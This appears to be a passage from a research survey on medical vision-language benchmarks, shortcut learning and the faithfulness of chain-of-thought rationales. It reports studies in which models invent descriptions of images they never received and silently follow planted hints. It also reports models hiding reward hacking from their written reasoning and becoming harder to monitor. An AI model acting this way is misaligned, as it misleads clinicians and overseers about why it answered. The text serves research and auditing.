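These NLI models are small and old by current standards, but the same method gives similar results on recent medical questions. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images, 7,706 in total. They gave models all or part of each question and averaged the results over 13 configurations of openly available models. They also built MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions, by removing or repairing questions that models could answer through shortcuts.

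| What the model received | Accuracy, six datasets | Accuracy, MedQA-MM subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the six datasets, the image added less than nine percentage points. Part of the 53.96% is legitimate, since the question often includes the patient's history, which a doctor would also use. The options-only score is harder to justify, because a list of possible answers contains no information about the patient and random guessing would get roughly 20%.

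Option writers sometimes made the right answer longer or more specific than the others, and used words like "always" and "never" in wrong answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite options to remove these cues while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points on 306 questions where length had been the cue, by 3.50 points on 101 with conspicuous wording such as "never", and by 4.77 points on 101 where only the right answer specified something like a location or direction.

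For the length cue, they also tracked which wrong options the models switched to. Models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. This is good evidence that the models had used the cue, though rewriting an option may also have made it more medically plausible.

The subset's 5.21% score for text alone is far below chance, probably because the selection favoured questions that models got wrong without the image. Even with everything supplied, the models scored only 26.59%, perhaps partly because some of the questions were flawed. Wang and colleagues attributed 29 of the 70 errors they classified to faults in the item or the data.

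Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the options differently, using text-only exam questions from the MedQA dataset. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. They asked six models to reason step by step on the original questions and then the altered ones. All six did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, fell from 92.65% to 83.82% accuracy, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.88% to 42.65%.

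Bedi and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that, since the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, a model that really reasoned should have kept its score. The original question only requires a model to find the best option, but the altered one requires it to be confident enough to reject every specific option. A competent doctor who picked the least bad answer would also lose marks, though the study had no human comparison to show how many. It does show that a correct answer, even with reasoning attached, often depended on the right option being listed for the model to recognise.

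### Images that nobody supplied

Those studies detected shortcuts from changes in the score. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also examined what models wrote when the image was missing. They asked models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. Using GPT-5 as the judge, they counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

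The descriptions of missing images were specific. When asked to look for a recent stroke on a brain scan, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side, named the artery involved and diagnosed a stroke. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings. The researchers had falsely stated in the prompt that an image was attached, which probably made mirages more likely. The companies' consumer apps detected a missing image more often than their programming interfaces did, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

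Later studies found comparable rates in other models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 VLMs. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with blank images and with images that did not match the question, and found rates between 45% and 88%. Training the models to refuse such inputs lowered the rates to between 3% and 18%, but the trained models also refused some valid images. One model, trained four times, refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending on the run.

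Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They described an image that would justify the chosen answer, and rarely wrote that they were relying on wording or on what is common. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those written with a real image. A reader would see a rationale that cites only visual findings for an answer that must have come from the text.

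The 70–80% figure is an average of ratios, and it somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of five-option medical questions, and about 44% without the images, so it kept 67% of its score. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept about half of its margin above that. The average also hides differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro kept only 49% of its accuracy on the same benchmark, according to counts that Asadi and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper.

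### A text-only model that wrote radiology explanations

The most extreme case in *Mirage* is Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image encoder, so it could not have used an image at all. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays.

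In the hypothetical pneumonia case, one has to swap the marker to show that the rationale is unfaithful. No test is needed here. The model never received the film, so nothing the explanation cites from it can have influenced the answer. Asadi and colleagues found some of the explanations indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, though they describe no blinded comparison in their methods section.

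GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's questions, options and reference explanations from radiologists' written reports, without seeing the X-rays (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *ReXVQA*). The text-only model was therefore learning to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had also written without seeing an image. Asadi and colleagues attribute the model's accuracy to hidden cues in the questions and the structure of the benchmark, but do not identify them. GPT-4o's habits as a question writer are an obvious candidate, given the evidence from machine-written NLI items. The model probably also benefited from some findings being much more common than others.

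The comparison with radiologists is also weaker than it sounds. Pal and colleagues tested three residents, doctors still training in radiology, on 200 questions, and the best scored 77.27%. The model had an advantage in learning how the questions were written, because it had practised on 100,000 similar ones and the residents had not. Its score is very little evidence that it can read an X-ray, and part of any VLM's score on this benchmark may also have little to do with that ability.

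### Guessing, and cleaning up the benchmarks

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks this way, and also by leaving the image out without telling the model. It scored lower on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, telling it to guess lowered its score in 23 subjects and raised it in five.

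They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also uses patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if an image were present. That is possible, but the guessing prompt also asked the model to write its reason for the answer, which could have changed the score by itself. Either way, a benchmark maker who relies on explicit guesses will miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

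In B-Clean, the proposed remedy, each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images and without being told that they are missing. The evaluator then removes every question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the rest, with the images included. With three models, this removed 74–77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

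The three quarters of questions that B-Clean removed were not necessarily all faulty, because it also removes questions that a model guesses correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random and independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are also unusually hard for these models, since all three had already answered them incorrectly once. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They also want evaluators to routinely report scores with and without images, and to keep benchmarks private or update them often so that the questions do not end up in training data.

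### Do models ignore an image they have?

None of this establishes that a VLM ignores the image when it receives one, and neither Asadi nor Wang and their colleagues claim that it does. There is a reason to suspect that it sometimes happens, though. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the usual training objective penalises a model for ignoring the image only by the amount of information the image adds. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss that exceeds the best possible loss by

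I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the wording of a yes-or-no question already makes "yes" 90% likely, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the image cannot reduce the loss by more than that. For a question where both answers are equally likely, it could save a full bit. The more a dataset's wording gives away, the less a model gains in training from learning to use the image.

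The gain is smaller but usually not zero, and frontier models do seem to use images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, so its earlier advantage had depended on the original set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, so it was almost certainly using the image. GPT-5 could therefore use the image on these questions, even though it exploited the options when it had no image.

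It is much harder to tell whether a model used the image for a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an image is present, the output alone is not enough to determine whether the model relied on it. As a substitute, the paper labels a response mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image. But suppose a model is asked whether a film shows fluid around the lung, and the film shows none. The model might answer "no" without the film because "no" is the more common answer, and "no" with the film because it has detected that the lung is clear. The two responses would match, even though the model used the image for the second. Telling these cases apart requires asking exactly the same question about a film for which the right answer is "yes".

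## How often models leave out a cue that changed their answer

With the cue experiment, researchers don't have to work out afterwards what determined an answer. They ask a question with and without one added feature, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the model's rationale mentions the feature.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct answer was always the first option. In another, it suggested an answer. Models such as GPT-3.5 followed these cues and wrote reasoning that did not mention them, according to Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

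### Two runs and a count

Chua and Evans took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. One asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answered A, Mississippian. When they put the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" in front of the question, the model chose B, Hohokam. They kept only cases like this, where the model switched to the cued answer.

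Another language model then reads each rationale and judges whether it reports the cue's effect. In one response to the temple-mound question, the model reasoned that Mississippian fitted best but that it should respect the professor's choice, which counts as disclosure. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds and for growing maize and squash. That rationale cites only legitimate features, although its claim about the mounds is false and the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

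Some answers switch by chance. Chua and Evans found that randomness or small differences in wording changed 1–5% of models' answers, while the cues they studied usually changed 10–30%. If 10% of answers switch when a cue is added, and one percentage point of that is chance, then a tenth of the rationales for the switched answers are right to leave the cue out. Counting those rationales as omissions slightly overstates how often models leave out a cue that changed their answer.

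DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks R1's training in reasoning, did so in 7%. Rates were much lower for other cues. When a user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, almost no rationale from any model mentioned the user's reply as the reason for switching.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a larger test of reasoning models. It used six kinds of hint, from a user's tentative opinion to a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, when a hint appeared to have determined the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The summary also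 points out that the models could have copied the hinted answer without reasoning at all. A hint's influence might be easier to see in the reasoning if the task couldn't be done without writing that reasoning out.

### Why one model has so many rates

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Across the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the share of rationales that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the variation.

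DeepSeek-R1 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much depends on the cue and the scoring.

| Study | Cue | What counted as disclosure | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | Saying that the cue changed the answer | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | A black square beside one option | The same | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | The same | 6% |
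| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | Mentioning the hint | 39% |
| Young | Five kinds of hint | Depending on the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young | The same five | A keyword match or, failing that, the verdict of three other models | 94.8% |

Young suggests that his rate is higher than Chen and colleagues' partly because his hints were more explicit. He also notes that the provider may have updated the model and that the judges applied different criteria.

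The last two rows describe the same responses. For hints that cited a professor, keyword matching roughly counts acknowledgments, since any reference to the professor is enough, while the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Keyword matching gave 97.3% for these hints, and the Claude judge gave 53.9%. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases the judge did not classify the stated reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes the order of the models, although Young describes the rankings as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with the Claude judge and first with keyword matching, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

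*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) argues that checking whether the reasoning mentions a cue is too weak a test. A model can mention the user's preference once and then endorse it without ever stating a decision to follow it. The paper therefore counts how often the model states in its reasoning that it intends to tailor the answer. This count measures only what the model writes, and the paper does not treat it as proof that the stated decision produced the answer.

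The measured omission rate also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Using keyword matching, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in 28.6% of their visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the hint appeared in 93% of reasoning traces and in none of the answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 55.4% of 10,506 cases had a mention only in the reasoning and 11.8% had none in either place, so someone reading only the final answers would have found no mention in about two-thirds of cases.

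### When training rewards following the hint

Chen and colleagues also studied models trained in environments where a model could earn reward without doing the intended task, for example by choosing the option a hint points to. Training made the models use the hints more, but according to Young, they disclosed using them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning as increasing reliance on hints without a proportional increase in disclosure.

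*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models that, instead of this training, received a prompt that software had repeatedly rewritten to raise the reward. It did this in three settings, one of which used MMLU questions with hints. When an optimized prompt led to frequent exploitation, its text often spelled out the strategy, so a developer could often find the exploit by reading the prompt. The strategy often appeared less consistently in the reasoning of trained models that exploited the reward, and a developer would have to rely on that reasoning to find an exploit learned through training.

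### Wrong hints on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, the exam dataset that Bedi and colleagues had altered. The cues were blunt, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy was 86–92% without hints and fell by 65 to 74 percentage points with wrong hints.

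ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of the wrong-hint cases but followed it about as often as the others. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions by keyword matching, which can miss a subtle reference. They also scored the explanations in the models' responses, where Young found far fewer mentions than in the reasoning. Following the hint can be reasonable, since a model has some reason to believe a user who says which answer is correct. The more serious problem is that the explanation then gives medical grounds for a wrong answer and leaves out the hint.

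Another test used answer position as the cue. The prompt contained three worked examples, all with the correct answer in position B. When the correct answer to the test question was in another position, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but it had almost no influence on the answers.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasoning steps affected the answer. Each step had to quote a phrase from the question. They replaced these phrases one at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked again, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. The difference was 28 percentage points for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude, though only ChatGPT's confidence interval excluded zero. They took this as likely evidence, but not proof, that the explanations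 were unfaithful.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. Average accuracy fell by one to five points after the removals, so they did more harm than good overall. The two rates hide this because they come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so its rate of corrections depends on 8 questions. Its published figures imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of the right answers and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Per 100 questions, that is four to five answers lost and two to three gained.

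The edit removes text from the question and leaves the written reasoning alone. It also can't establish that the model ignored the removed phrase just because the answer stays the same. A doctor who used three signs to diagnose a disease could have reached the same diagnosis with any one of them missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that the redaction marks may also have affected the answers.

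In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. These questions contained no hints, so the ratings measure plausibility. ChatGPT, which the physicians preferred, was one of the two models that had almost never mentioned a hint.

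*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger medical benchmark of 1,804 questions. Each question was asked once without a hint and 14 times with one, since each of the seven kinds of hint pointed to two different options in turn. The researchers tested seven models but left o4-mini-high out of the count of acknowledged hints because it often returned no explicit reasoning. Of the other six, QwQ-32B acknowledged the hints most often, in up to 84% of the cases where it switched to the hinted option. GPT-4o did so in 20–30% of such cases.

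Here too, the rate varied greatly with the type of hint. It averaged below 10% when the hint was in structured data attached to the question or referred to the model's own earlier answer. Earlier-answer hints also had the lowest rate in Young's study, at 35.5%. Hints that cited clinical guidelines barely reduced either disclosure or resistance.

On a 500-question subset of an existing dataset, models that gave in to hints more often also acknowledged them more often, with a correlation of −0.72 between acknowledging hints and resisting them. Ji and colleagues misread this correlation as showing that the more suggestible models were less open about the hints. It is weak evidence for either claim, because it comes from so few models and was close to zero (−0.03) on the benchmark's own questions. The paper also measures acknowledgment inconsistently. Its formula gives the share of all responses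 that both switched answers and acknowledged the hint, while its chart shows the share of switched responses that acknowledged it. If the correlation used the formula, part of the negative relationship follows from the definition, because the share that switched and acknowledged the hint can't exceed the share that switched.

### Cues in the image

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) compared written and visual cues in vision-language models, using 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it. The written cues were a hint in the question, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Each question had one version where the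 cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model mentioned the cue when it got the first version right and the second wrong.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned the cues far more often than other models, whose rate was effectively zero. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. They mentioned a hint written on the image fairly often, but almost never mentioned a box's thickness or an object's left-right position. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable.

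In some rationales that omitted the cue, the model reasoned correctly toward the right answer, then abruptly chose the other one. An auditor could look for such reversals as a sign that something was wrong, even without knowing what the cue was. These reversals were less common with visual cues, which the models were also less likely to name.

### More disclosure without more resistance

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, to name the colour of a polygon in a picture. In one case it correctly answered purple. After the researchers added marks to the picture suggesting red, it answered red, and its rationale did not mention the marks.

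The main comparison used 50 pictures that the model had answered correctly without cues. When misleading marks in the picture pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer for 44 of them, and its rationale mentioned no cue in 40 of those errors. When the researchers also added a written hint pointing to the same wrong answer, errors rose to 49, but the number with no cue mentioned in the rationale fell to 6.

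The two figures can move in opposite directions because

silent-error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors that acknowledge a cue).

The rate of silent errors is 88% × (1 − 4/44) = 80% with the marks alone, and 98% × (1 − 43/49) = 12% when the written hint is added. An evaluation that reported only silent errors would therefore show a large improvement, even though the model with both cues was wrong on all but one of the pictures.

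The added disclosure was also incomplete. Of the 49 rationales that accompanied an error, 35 mentioned only the written hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. So 41 left out the marks, although the marks alone had misled the model on 44 pictures. A reader who saw the written hint mentioned could easily have stopped looking for another cause.

The rise from 44 to 49 errors is small, and its confidence interval includes zero after correction for the study's 24 comparisons. The fall in silent errors is much larger. Three of the four open models showed the same pattern with polygons. With recoloured photographs, both errors and silent errors rose in all four models. The written hint also made the misleading message stronger and easier to mention, so the result doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it.

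When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told models to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, errors increased in seven of 12 combinations of model and task and decreased in three. On 40 matched polygon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from six to none, but it still made 39 errors. On recoloured photographs, its error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Newer commercial models also gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon pictures and acknowledged a cue every time. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model's behaviour on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

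### From planted cues to learned shortcuts

Almost all of this evidence concerns cues that an experimenter planted in the input. When the cue is a professor's opinion, the model can repeat it in its rationale. In the pneumonia case, the cue is hospital A's marker, a small piece of metal on the film. The model learned in training to connect the marker with the disease, and no sentence in the input states that connection. Another difference is that a user's hint may be reasonable evidence about the answer, while the marker never is.

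The models trained on an exploitable reward are an intermediate case, because the hint was still in the prompt but training had strengthened the habit of following it. Their disclosure rate of less than 2% suggests that models may disclose a learned habit even less often than an ordinary cue, although that figure comes from a single study.

Balasubramanian and colleagues came closer to learned shortcuts by using two image datasets with no cue planted for the experiment. In the first, a set of waterbirds and landbirds, the background usually matches the bird. In the second, the celebrity photo set CelebA, blond hair is more common among women, so gender can serve as a shortcut for hair colour. Across 12 models, between 41% and 94% of the rationales examined cited the background as contributing to the answer. Many rationales mentioned the person's gender, but the share that cited it as contributing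 to the answer was 0% for 11 models and 1% for the other.

Part of this contrast may arise because the models relied less on gender than on background. Accuracy was at most 10 points lower when gender pointed to the wrong hair colour, compared with up to 64 points when the background pointed to the wrong kind of bird. Many of the rationales that left out gender may therefore have been accurate, although there were no edited pairs of photographs to show which individual answers depended on it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two datasets, 7 points for background and 5 for gender, yet it reported relying on background in 70% of cases and on gender in 0%.

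The general finding also applies to learned shortcuts, so a rationale that omits the marker is weak evidence that the model did not use it. The percentages do not transfer as well, because a single model mentioned the cue between 6% and 95% of the time, depending on the cue and the scoring. Models probably seldom mention a small, medically irrelevant marker, since it resembles the thicker box more than the professor's opinion. They can mention other learned shortcuts more often, as the bird backgrounds show.

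Balasubramanian and colleagues note that they ran no controlled experiments with biased training data. Measuring how often rationales leave out a learned shortcut would require training a vision-language model on data with a known shortcut, editing that shortcut in new images, and counting how many rationales mention it when the answer changes.

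## What a medically sound rationale shows about the decision

A radiologist in the pneumonia case might read the model's rationale as a list of what the decision depended on. Because the list contains only legitimate features, the radiologist might then conclude that the decision did not depend on a shortcut.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The radiologist can check the second premise by reading the text, but not the first, which is about how the text relates to the model's computation.

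*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. The stated steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. A radiologist who approves a rationale is mainly judging its soundness, whereas the first premise concerns completeness. Under these conditions, a model need not report every internal calculation, but it must mention the marker, which is clearly a critical cause because swapping it changes the diagnosis.

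Researchers often assume that a model's chain of thought reflects its actual computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

### How a shortcut can stay out of the rationale

A VLM has already processed the image when it generates its first word, and by then its internal activity may favour "pneumonia" so strongly that nothing in the rationale could change the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A model that got "pneumonia" from the marker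 could likewise work backwards and look for a finding to cite, which films of very ill patients will often contain.

Training on radiologists' reports, which presumably never cite a marker, can have a similar effect. Even if the model diagnosed pneumonia from the marker, the text most likely to accompany that diagnosis is a description of an opacity. Barez and colleagues give a comparable example, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar training cases and explains it with textbook medicine. This explanation for the omission is inferred from how the models learn. However, the text-only model that explained X-rays it had never received shows that a model can learn the style of an explanation without learning to read the film.

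A shortcut can also change how much weight a real finding gets. Suppose a film shows a faint shadow at the base of the lung, which could be pneumonia or a shallow breath, and the model diagnoses pneumonia if the film has A's marker but not if it has B's. When the model writes "faint opacity, consistent with pneumonia" about a film from A, the sentence is true, and the shadow did affect the answer, because erasing it would have changed the diagnosis. The rationale omits only that the same shadow would not have been enough on a film from B. An auditor who tested whether the cited finding mattered would find that it did, and might wrongly clear the model.

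Finally, the finding and the marker may both point to pneumonia, and the model may name only the finding. Barez and colleagues argue that language models compute along several routes at once, while a written explanation usually describes only one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described only the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Leaving out the marker does little harm on a film with an obvious opacity, because the model would have given the same answer without the marker, but the marker may determine the answer on a film where the opacity is faint.

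Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from arithmetic problems and small language models. It makes them credible explanations for why a radiology model's rationale might omit a shortcut, but it doesn't show how common each mechanism is in radiology.

### Two models with the same rationales

A thought experiment shows why closer reading would not solve the problem. Two models, trained on films from hospitals A and B, score the opacity in each film from 0 to 10. The first answers "pneumonia" if the score is at least 5. The second adds 3 points if the film has A's marker, and answers "pneumonia" if the total is at least 8. Training could produce the second rule because pneumonia is more common at A, so weaker evidence is enough to predict it there.

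Every film from A carries A's marker, so on those films the second rule also requires an opacity score of at least 5, and the two models give the same answer. If they also write the same rationale each time, describing the opacity, even an expert auditor who read both models' output for A's entire archive would find no difference between them.

Replacing A's marker with B's does separate them, provided that the auditor chooses a suitable film.

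| Film | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity score 6, A's marker | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Opacity score 6, B's marker | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Opacity score 9, A's marker | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Opacity score 9, B's marker | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |

The swap does not change the answer when the opacity is obvious, so a test using only clear cases would miss the second model's shortcut.

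### How much evidence is a clean rationale?

The thought experiment stipulates that the second model never mentions the marker. A real model might mention it sometimes, in which case a clean rationale is some evidence that the marker was not used. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability, before reading, that the model used the marker on a film. Let *d* be the probability that the rationale mentions the marker if the model used it, and *m* the probability that it mentions the marker if the model did not. After a clean rationale,

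P(used | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)].

Suppose *p* is 30% and *m* is 0, meaning the model never mentions a marker it did not use. Out of 1,000 films, the model uses the marker on 300. If it discloses half of those cases, 150 of the 300 rationales are clean, along with all 700 from the other films. The model therefore used the marker in 150 of the 850 films with clean rationales, or 17.6%. If it discloses only 2% of the cases, the figure is 294 out of 994, or 29.6%, so a clean rationale barely lowers the auditor's estimate from the original 30%.

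| Share of marker-based answers disclosed | Probability of use after a clean rationale |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 25.5% |
| 2% | 29.6% |

These rates are only illustrative. Measured disclosure rates vary greatly with the cue and the scoring, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no rate to put into the formula.

Reading more rationales may not help much either. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model uses the marker on all its films. If such a model had an independent 2% chance of mentioning the marker on each film, 100 rationales that don't mention it would lower the 30% to about 5%. But whether a model mentions the marker probably depends on how it learned to write. Suppose half of marker-using models never mention it, and the other half mention it on 4% of films. The average is still 2%, but 100 rationales without a mention would lower the probability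 only to about 18%, and reading more could not lower it below 17.6%.

For some shortcuts *m* is far from zero. A model trained on radiologists' reports may mention most visible chest drains, for example, whether or not they affected its diagnosis. If *d* and *m* are equal, they cancel out of the formula and the probability stays at 30%. The text then indicates whether the film shows a drain, but not whether the model relied on it.

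### The case for reading the reasoning

The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that, on hard problems, the text is part of the computation. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so when a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Whatever determines the answer should then tend to show up in the text. Barez and colleagues accept that this may hold for some complex tasks. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which AI agents' written reasoning revealed reward hacking, where an agent earns its training reward without doing the intended task. A monitor can detect such behaviour from some sign of the plan, even if the account is incomplete.

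Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object to how researchers measure unfaithfulness. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because turning a model's distributed computation into a line of text always loses something. In some of their models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing more computation at answer time also made models mention the hints much more often.

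That correction is fair if the aim is to find out whether the model really used the steps it stated. It is little help to someone looking for a shortcut, because the auditor is worried about a rationale that is accurate but omits the marker.

The argument from hard problems is also weakest for the kind of task discussed here. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained could recognise the hospital without generating any text. A VLM does not need to write "this film has hospital A's marker" to use that fact. The argument is more promising for tasks such as planning treatment from a long medical record, where the model has to combine many facts. Even there, one of the steps could depend on a shortcut.

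Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's mathematics tests. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

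Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning.

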